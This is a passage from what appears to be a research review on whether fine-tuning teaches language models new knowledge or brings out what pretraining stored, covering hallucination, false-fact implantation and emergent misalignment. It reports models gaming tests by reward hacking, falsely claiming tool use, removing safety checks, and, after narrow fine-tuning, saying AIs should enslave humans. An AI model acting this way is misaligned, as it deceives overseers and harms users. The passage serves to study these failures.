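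Shuffling the answers among similar questions would help separate these explanations. If the model learns the true answers about supposedly unknown facts faster than the shuffled ones, it probably already had some trace of the true ones. The control isn't perfect, because a false answer may be especially slow to learn if it contradicts something the model half knows.

### Unknown facts that the model may know

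As with pass@k, 170 failures may only mean that the model rarely gives the right answer. The sampling temperature of 0.5 makes such answers even rarer, because a one-token answer that is a tenth as probable as the most probable one appears only a hundredth as often. The probes in *Inside-Out* also identified some correct answers that models had failed to produce in 1,000 attempts.

Grading errors can also hide knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. They checked 100 answers that didn't match and found that ten were paraphrases of the reference or differed from it in how specific they were.

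Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, found that a fact's category can change without training on that fact. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on maybe-known facts and then sorted all the facts again. Of those that had been weakly known or unknown, 10.7% moved up to maybe known or highly known. Much of this was noise, because 5.1% also moved up when they tested the model twice without fine-tuning it. But 3,618 became highly known after fine-tuning, including 527 that had been unknown, while none did in the retest.

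Li and colleagues suggest that the model worked out some of these facts from related ones. Of the entities in facts that rose from weakly known to maybe known, 77% were linked to an entity in a maybe-known fact. They don't give the same figure for facts that failed to improve, so such links may be just as common there. Training may instead have helped the model retrieve facts it had already stored.

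*Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a fact as known only if the model recalls it consistently. It also cites work that found recall to be a bigger obstacle than storage. The stricter standard makes the known group more reliable but puts more half-known facts in the unknown group. Evaluators who want to measure teaching need a group of facts that the model almost certainly lacks.

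### How new facts damage old ones

Here, "hallucination" means a wrong answer after fine-tuning to a question the model knew the answer to before, though researchers often use the word for any confident false statement by a model. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts, its overall accuracy on held-out questions fell from a peak of 37.5% to 25.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training on maybe-known facts for just as long barely reduced overall accuracy, from 43.6% to 43.2%.

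A simple formula fitted the results across their mixtures:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has fitted, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown, fitting all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the actual run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, which is also 4.2 points.

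Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The smallest Qwen model learned the question format in one or two passes, then lost about 15 points on held-out known facts as it learned the unknown ones. They also tried training only some parts of the model (all figures are accuracy in percent):

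| Parts trained | Unknown facts in training | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Everything | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Everything, known facts only | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Feed-forward layers process each word separately. With these layers frozen and only the attention layers trained, the model learned the task but almost none of the new facts, so this run was nearly pure elicitation. Evaluators could also train only the attention layers on a mixed dataset. If most of the gain from full training remains, new facts contributed little to it. This inference is much less safe for skills, because attention layers might well learn a new procedure.

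### Is damage a sign of teaching?

A model can learn many new facts from fine-tuning without losing much accuracy on held-out ones, so a small drop in that accuracy doesn't show that fine-tuning taught it little. Kaplan and colleagues taught models the countries of up to a million invented places. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by as much as 39 points when the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", but by no more than four when they were random codes. The model learned the new facts perfectly in both cases.

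They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links each subject to an answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by approximately:

η × ⟨uᵧ, uₐ − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, uᵧ is the output direction for answer y, uₐ is the direction for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average direction of the model's current predictions. The last term measures how similar the model's representations of the two subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, while learning a fact about a random code affects Milan much less. Partly scrambled names fall in between, as the formula predicts. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for random codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two levels of scrambling, and 10.3 for realistic names.

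A change in the training method can also prevent most of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy that had learned only the question format. This reduced the drop on held-out facts from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing knowledge before teaching it much that is new. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biographies of new people, performance on the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, while the models had still learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the old people helped performance recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

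Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, reported heavy damage after only three passes, although they use 20 when they want a model to learn most of its unknown facts. To be much surer which facts the model knew, they invented people and continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B on some of these people's biographical details. They then fine-tuned it on four kinds of detail. When every fact of one kind was unknown, accuracy on held-out known facts of that kind fell by more than half. The damage was much milder when the fine-tuning data included some known facts of the same kind. Whether a whole kind was new mattered more than the overall share of unknown facts.

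These researchers disagree about the cause. Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to people's names as it hallucinated more, and that adding a few known facts late in training largely reversed both changes. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable, and attributed the problem to corrupted memories in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues' table fits that account better, because training the feed-forward layers alone caused all the usual damage. This result doesn't rule out a role for attention, since changes in feed-forward layers can alter what later attention layers respond to.

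### Surprising facts spread further

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied a related side effect: new facts turning up where they don't belong. They trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text about people associating joy with the colour vermilion, a model also began to describe polluted water as vermilion. To measure this spill-over, they divided the probability of the text's keyword (here, "vermilion") after training by its probability before, and averaged that ratio over unrelated prompts on the same theme.

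The probability a model gave the keyword in the training text before training predicted well how much the word would spread. Keywords with a probability below about one in 1,000 (a loss of 10 bits) tended to spread, while more probable ones spread very little. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and it was already visible after a model had seen a text three times.

Spill-over therefore suggests that the training data surprised the model, but surprise depends on the text's wording as well as on what the model already knew. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the texts that caused the most spill-over so that they led up to the keyword gradually, spill-over fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models. The models still memorised the original texts.

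### Testing on facts absent from training

Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the test facts out of the training data. If the test facts also can't be worked out from the training facts, a higher score on them must come from format, better guessing, or better use of what the model already knew. This argument doesn't work for rules such as the "-ka" plural, because a model can learn the rule in training and apply it to new nouns.

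Gekhman and colleagues removed every training example that shared a subject or an answer with the test set. A model trained on highly known facts got 60.1% of the held-out maybe-known facts right, while one trained on maybe-known facts got 69.9%. Both training sets taught the same format, so format can't explain the difference. The second model got only 1.0% of the held-out unknown facts right, which suggests lucky guesses contributed little. Most of the second model's 9.8-point advantage therefore looks like elicitation.

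Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, asked whether reinforcement learning can make a model better at recalling facts. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that already writes out its reasoning, on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. On test questions, exact matches rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. A looser score, which also counts right answers inside longer phrases, rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Format therefore explains much of the 27-point gain in exact matches, but not about ten points of it.

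Better recall could plausibly explain those ten points. The looser score also rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which is based on Google searches, and by 2.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Training the model to give the TriviaQA answers directly, without reasoning, did much worse. That model scored about 26%, compared with 45.2% for the original model when it also had to answer without reasoning.

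But Ma and Hewitt don't describe removing facts that appear in both the training and test questions, and TriviaQA has many. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) found that 71.7% of TriviaQA's test questions share an answer with a training question. A shared answer alone is weak evidence of a shared fact, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the same study's finding that 33.6% of test questions repeat a training question, sometimes in other words.

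The original model missed 40% of the whole test. If it missed the same share of these repeated questions, learning three quarters of the missed answers would produce the entire ten-point gain. Learning that many seems unlikely, because reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes gives it. Learned answers could still account for part of the gain, since a model that occasionally guesses the right name can learn from the reward that the guess was correct. Scoring the original and trained models only on test questions with no counterpart in training would show how much of the improvement remains.

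## What happens when training contradicts pretraining?

Training a model on a wrong answer can also show whether it had already learned the right one. Evaluators fine-tune one copy of the base model towards the answer that pretraining favours and another towards the opposite answer, then compare how much training each copy needs. If the second copy needs much more, the model probably favoured the first answer before fine-tuning. If the model favoured neither answer, both copies should need about the same amount.

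Log-odds are a convenient way to express how strongly a model favours an answer:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the answer, and log-odds are measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A probability of 99% has log-odds of 4.6 nats, 50% has zero and 1% has −4.6. Moving a belief from 99% to 1% therefore takes a change of about 9.2 nats, while moving it from 50% to 1% takes about 4.6.

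Suppose the evaluators train each copy until it gives its target answer a probability of 99%. If the model starts at 99% for the true answer, the copy trained toward that answer has no distance to cover, while the copy trained toward the false answer has to move 9.2 nats in log-odds. If the model starts at 50%, each copy has to move 4.6 nats. The difference between the two distances is always twice the starting log-odds of the true answer, because anything both copies have to learn, such as the answer format, cancels out when one distance is subtracted from the other.

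The number of training steps is a poor measure of this distance, because each step moves the log-odds in proportion to the model's error. A confidently wrong model moves quickly at first, then slows as its error shrinks, so most of the steps come near the end. In the simplest case, where gradient descent adjusts a single log-odds in small steps, lowering a probability from 99% to 1% takes only about 5% more steps than lowering it from 50% to 1%. If the evaluators stop at 10%, starting from 99% takes about 55% more steps, so they should compare the copies early in training.

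### Data that fit two rules

A milder version of the test uses training data that fit two rules and checks which one the model adopts. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 such tasks in *Learning Which Features Matter*. In one, every sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labeled 0 had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two, so a model that had learned the grammatical rule and one that had learned to look for "the" would give opposite answers.

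They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the standard RoBERTa-Base, which had trained on about 30 billion. They also replaced up to 1% of the training data with contrary examples, which fitted the grammatical rule but not the surface one:

| Words of pretraining text | Contrary examples needed before the grammatical rule began to win |
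|---|---|
| 1 million | the change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | often none |

The original labels fitted both rules equally well, so they can't have taught a model to prefer grammar. The steady shift in the table suggests that the preference came from pretraining, although Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for some of the smaller datasets, which may have contributed to the shift.

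Most of the models, even those with little pretraining, could learn either rule when only one fitted the labels. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models come to represent grammatical features early but need far more text before they prefer to use them. A probe could therefore find a grammatical feature in a model that would ignore it in fine-tuning. But the test of what the models represented also fine-tuned them on thousands of labeled examples, so some may have learned the rule during the test.

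Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict how many contrary examples a model would need. Their models had to pick out grammatical sentences, but the training data also contained a shortcut, such as grammatical sentences starting with words like "often". They measured how easily a model could learn each rule separately, using the description length that Voita and Titov had proposed for probes. Across 20 pairs of rules, the easier the grammatical rule was relative to the shortcut, the fewer contrary examples the model needed to reach near-perfect scores. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to reinforcement learning.

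However, a model can find a rule easy without having learned it before. Lovering and colleagues also trained a small network, with no pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was to check whether the sequence contained a 2. When the true rule was that it contained a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the shortcut. But when the rule was that the first and last numbers matched, it kept making errors even if a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. A preference for one rule is therefore evidence of prior knowledge only if a less pretrained model doesn't share it, which is why the comparison by Warstadt and colleagues is more informative.

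### Drifting back towards pretraining

If what a model learned in pretraining still affects it after fine-tuning, undoing the fine-tuning should be easier than continuing it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* with three Llama models that had only been pretrained. They fine-tuned each model on three datasets, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data, and collected every checkpoint's answers to new prompts. Then they trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers, and earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to quite large (0.2268 against 0.3229).

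These losses also depend on how predictable the answers are. If early checkpoints give more repetitive answers, any model will fit them with a lower loss. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would correct for this, much as EDL subtracts the final loss.

Ji and colleagues also looked for what they call rebound. They trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining.

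They explain this by treating a model as a compressed copy of all its training data. Under their assumptions, further training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning set, the model's fit to the fine-tuning set worsens on the order of 1,000 times faster than its fit to the pretraining text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the same explanation to individual training examples.

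The rebound experiment is weak evidence of a return to pretraining, because the negative examples showed the model how to give negative answers. Further training on unrelated text would be a better test, since it would favour neither kind of answer. Another possible reason why models with more positive training fell further is that the extra examples taught them to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones more sharply, which would make it easier to switch from one to the other.

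### Learning to give the opposite answer

Training that contradicts pretraining is hard to interpret mainly because a model that already has a feature can learn flipped labels quickly by reversing its output. Quick learning against the prior can therefore be a sign of prior knowledge.

Suppose evaluators show a model 1,000 nouns with irregular plurals, each paired with a candidate plural that is correct half the time. If they reverse every label, a model that knows the plurals only has to learn that "correct" now means "incorrect". A model that doesn't know them has to memorise every label. An ideal learner would need roughly this much information from the labels:

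| Labels | Learner that knows the plurals (bits) | Learner that knows none (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| True | almost 0 | 1,000 |
| All reversed | a few | 1,000 |
| A random half reversed | about 1,000 | 1,000 |

Evaluators who compared only true and fully reversed labels would find almost no difference for either learner, and might conclude that neither knew the plurals. Reversing a random half of the labels avoids this mistake, because neither keeping nor inverting every answer fits them. If a model learns fully reversed labels much faster than half-reversed ones, it probably had the knowledge and learned to invert it. Real models are not ideal learners, so they might start slowly on the reversed labels and then improve suddenly.

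The measure used by Lovering and colleagues has the same ambiguity by design. They treat a rule and its reverse as the same feature, since either one predicts the labels perfectly. That is reasonable for testing whether a model has a feature, but it doesn't show which answer the model favours.

Held-out facts also help separate the two cases. If training on 500 reversed plurals reverses the model's answers on 500 others, the model has learned a general reversal. If only the trained plurals change, it has learned new answers to particular questions, though it may still hold the old ones. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that training models not to rely on a biased feature made that feature easier to extract from their activations, so a change in answers doesn't show that the old information is gone. A probe trained on unrelated facts,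 or a task that depends on the changed fact without asking about it, can check whether the old answer remains.

### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used both kinds of check to test how deeply a model can come to believe something false. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false fact, another language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on these documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The 24 facts fell into four groups:

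| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before they end | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They measured depth of belief in three ways. First, they tested whether the model used the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they tested whether the model kept the belief under pressure, such as a warning that it had just been trained on something false, or a debate with another model. Third, they checked whether probes classed the false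 statement as true.

In the behavioural tests, the models treated most of the facts as true, but they did so inconsistently for the obvious errors. The model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law in physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Fine-tuning had evidently changed many of the model's answers without removing its earlier knowledge.

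Ordinary truth probes classed most of the implanted facts as true. Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test on an 8-billion-parameter model, training probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements and testing them on facts left out of that training. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. Even when a probe identifies a false fact, this doesn't establish that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text, and a probe could pick up on that.

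Plausibility affected the results much as the log-odds argument predicts. The probability the original model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Models usually began to show the false belief after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents kept helping with the obviously false facts. Slocum and colleagues did not compare these numbers with how many documents it takes to teach the true version of each fact, so a fact that is slow to implant may just be complicated. The facts about later events also contradicted nothing in the training data, so implanting them is weak evidence that training can override a belief.

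To test whether the models were only playing along, Slocum and colleagues told a copy that had not been fine-tuned to pretend that the false facts were true. The copy did well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept to the false facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt, and the model also abandoned these facts under push-back more easily than facts trained in separately. These results are good evidence against simple pretence, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that role-play and dependence on context remain concerns even for implanted beliefs.

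### Testing a belief with more training

A belief can pass all these tests and still fail to guide what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is checked, such as by ending a program before the tests run. A model that learns to do this through reinforcement learning can also become deceptive or harmful in other settings. Telling the model during training that the hacks are acceptable prevents most of this wider effect, so they asked whether implanting the same belief beforehand would work too.

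Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then endorsed this view on direct questions, in related tasks and in debate. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat on coding problems, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a measure of misaligned behaviour across four runs, compared with between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs for models not trained on the documents. The documents changed what the model said about reward hacking but did not have the prompt's protective effect.

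Jose and Stastny trained another copy of the model on about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not appear to have. After this copy learned to reward hack, it justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. They conclude that synthetic documents, at this scale, can form new associations but do not easily override existing ones.

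That fits the idea that pretraining left a strong prior, but Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may also have strengthened the model's link between reward hacking and bad behaviour enough to outweigh any protective effect. One of their measures of misalignment had already risen before the reinforcement learning, perhaps because the model responded negatively to the belief the documents instilled. They tested only one model and one training environment.

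Further training could also show, in simpler cases, whether a model's belief has changed or only its output has been reversed. After training a model on reversed labels for irregular plurals, evaluators could train it on ten correct labels and test it on the remaining plurals. Ten labels can't teach hundreds of irregular plurals, so if the model's other answers became correct again, it must have kept the knowledge throughout.

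## What does broad change from narrow training show?

Fine-tuning on one narrow task sometimes changes how a model behaves in unrelated situations. This looks like elicitation, because if the data didn't specify the new behaviour, training must have selected a disposition the model already had.

Broad change alone doesn't show that fine-tuning brought out something the model had already learned, because a new habit can spread as easily as an old one. If developers fine-tune a model to answer maths questions in capital letters, it may well start to answer everything in capitals, because nothing in the data limits the habit to maths. Broad change is stronger evidence when the new behaviour has content that the fine-tuning data lacked.

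### Insecure code

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Every response contained only code, with a security flaw that neither the request nor the response mentioned. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the function in the response also lets anyone on the computer change the copy.

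After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. For example, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

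The argument here depends on the content of the programs rather than the amount of information in them, since six thousand programs contain plenty. They contained no views on how AIs should treat humans, so the model must have drawn those views from earlier training.

The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for instance to teach a class. This training did not produce similar misalignment, and neither did training on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the code implies, since hiding a flaw from a user is malicious, unlike supplying one on request. A model would need to have already learned something about malice to respond to that difference.

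The control result could also arise if the original model already tended to write flawed code when asked to for a class, because training on these examples would then have changed it very little. A much lower loss for the original model on the control data than on the other dataset would favour this explanation.

Betley and colleagues also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model that had only been pretrained, so the effect doesn't require earlier safety training. This model answered every question with code, so the researchers placed the questions inside a request for a small web application. It gave misaligned answers more often than the instruction-tuned version, but some answers were hard to classify. For example, a script that displays "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

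### Persona features

If training selected an existing disposition, researchers should be able to find it in the model. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for it in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features much as a crosscoder does, but for one model at a time. They trained it on pretraining text so its features would reflect concepts the model had formed before the narrow fine-tuning.

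They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, and all of the copies became broadly misaligned. To find the cause, they used a form of model diffing:

1. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions.
2. They added each feature to the original model's activations and kept the ten that made its answers most misaligned.
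3. They subtracted these features from the fine-tuned models' activations, which made those models less misaligned.

In ordinary text, the strongest feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

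This is the best evidence for a stored disposition, because the feature came from pretraining, became more active with fine-tuning, and affected the behaviour in both directions. But a model needs a representation of villains just to predict the next line of a novel, so having one doesn't mean the model was already disposed to answer users like a villain. Fine-tuning may have linked that representation to how the model answers users.

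A single feature doesn't explain the whole change either. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other features became less active as misalignment emerged, and that restoring some of them could realign the model. For many of the features that worked best, suppressing them in the original model did little to make it misaligned.

Another concern is that the training data may have carried the disposition after all. Betley and colleagues got some misalignment by training GPT-4o on number sequences, but a copy of the model that was told to be evil had written the sequences, which often included numbers such as 666. To avoid such data, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only scores for its own attempts, yet it became misaligned, and some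 of its chains of thought mentioned a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

### Small updates and a shared direction

Two other studies from 2025 also suggest that a simple change can cause misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and others fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, and found misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent, and a rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix was enough to cause misalignment.

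The update's small size is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning taught the behavior or only brought it out, because a model that already understands harm needs to learn very little to start giving harmful answers. The small size does suggest that the model didn't learn each harmful opinion separately.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and others averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them more aligned. The directions from models trained on different data had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. A shared direction would fit the idea that all these datasets bring out the same disposition.

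That similarity seems to depend on the datasets having a similar format, according to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They compared directions from models trained on advice, code and statements of odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
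| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and odd tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Removing another model's direction could even increase misalignment. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

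These results are evidence against a single direction that every misaligned model shares. They are compatible with several stored dispositions, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues found. Their models trained on insecure code talked more about control and made fewer harmful suggestions to users than those trained on bad advice, and a different set of features became active.

### A quick return

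Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with very little data. They took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples. (The paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Afterward, 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead of secure code for the same number of steps, 0.5% were still misaligned.

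So few examples could hardly have taught the model to behave well from scratch, so its earlier good behaviour must have survived the bad training. But this doesn't show that the bad disposition also existed before that training. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment can disappear while some of the narrow habit remains.

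The speed of the return may partly reflect superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters alternately on bad and sound financial advice. Forty examples of sound advice realigned the model, and a second round of bad advice then failed to misalign it again. However, the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. Repeating this check with secure and insecure code would show how much the 140-example result depends on length.

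### Misalignment that the tests miss or invent

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in many models, but its measured rate is less reliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates can behave quite differently, and that a single rate can count lost ability as misalignment. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained GPT-4o on human-written answers. The model's answers became misaligned and incoherent at the same time, and almost no misalignment remained once they excluded checkpoints that were too incoherent. Harmless human-written data had nearly the same effect as bad data.

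A low rate of misalignment can also hide a real change. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on programming tests, and the models scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment. But they were more likely to claim that they had used tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks when this helped them reach a goal. An evaluator who asked only the standard questions would have concluded that the training had only narrow effects.

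### Answering from another century

Broad change can be harmless. *Weird Generalization* (Betley and others, December 2025) reports that training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it lived in another century. Damage to safety training can't explain this, because safety rules don't specify what century it is.

The bird-name example also separates what a model knows from how it tends to behave more clearly than the insecure-code example does. A list of old bird names can't teach a model about telegraphs or horse-drawn carriages, so a model that starts to mention them must have learned about them in pretraining. The list could have taught the model when to use that knowledge, but only if it had connected the old names with their period.

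*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) treats living in the 19th century as a target and provides 81 questions to test for it. Some are direct, such as what year it is, and others are indirect, such as where someone should go if they fall seriously ill. The indirect questions are the better test, because a model that had only learned to give an old date would still give modern answers to them. The paper also lists seven forbidden keywords, including "Victorian" and "industrial revolution", presumably to stop the training data from naming the period.

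### The broad solution may be easier to find

A rival explanation, which doesn't require a stored character, is that training produces broad misalignment because it is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. Soligo, Turner and others argue for this difference in a 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*.

A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are:

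a + b × m

Here m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, and a and b are trainable numbers. At the start, a is −4.6 and b is 0, so the model gives harmful answers 1% of the time on every subject. Developers then train it only on harmful medical advice. Since m is 1 for every training example, each step raises a and b equally. When harmful answers to medical questions reach 99%, both numbers have risen by 4.6, so a is 0 and the model gives harmful answers to half of all non-medical questions.

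A narrow solution, with a at −4.6 and b at 9.2, would fit the medical data equally well. But it is further from the starting point (9.2 compared with 6.5), and nothing in the data favours it. The developers would have to include good answers on other subjects for training to reach it.

This toy model depends on a single number, a, that makes answers on every subject more harmful, but it contains nothing like a character with a set of traits. In a language model, pretraining would have to supply something equivalent to a. Both accounts therefore imply that the language model represented harm in a general way before fine-tuning. They differ on whether it also already had a tendency to act on that representation.

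### Telling the two accounts apart

Li and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning made models more harmful on questions that resembled the training data than on other questions. If it had switched on a general villain, one might expect the models to become about equally harmful everywhere. Before fine-tuning six instruction-tuned models on harmful data, the researchers measured how far each model's activations for 822 test prompts were from its average for the training prompts. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the answers were after fine-tuning, but only −0.07 with how harmful they were before.

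These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so they would be weaker for single prompts. Format also affected misalignment, which fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they asked the insecure-code model to answer in Python.

Li and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models before that training, when a prompt made them behave badly. The table gives averages over four models:

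| What made the model harmful | Harm score (0–100) | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| An instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight harmful answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't an evil persona, since a prompted persona doesn't fade with distance. But the correlation of −0.08 is an average over models that differed widely. When Olmo was given an evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66, almost the same as after fine-tuning (−0.65), while for Gemma it was +0.69. A persona might also become active only in contexts that resemble its training, and it would then fade with distance too.

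The harm scores are more helpful for telling elicitation from teaching. An instruction alone made the models' answers more harmful than fine-tuning did, so the models could already write harmful answers, and fine-tuning changed when they wrote them.

Changing the pretraining data would be a more direct test, because a model can't have stored a character that never appeared in that data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried a version of this with four models whose pretraining data differed in its discussion of AI, including one with extra material on aligned behaviour and one with some material filtered out. These changes affected the models' initial behaviour, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets.

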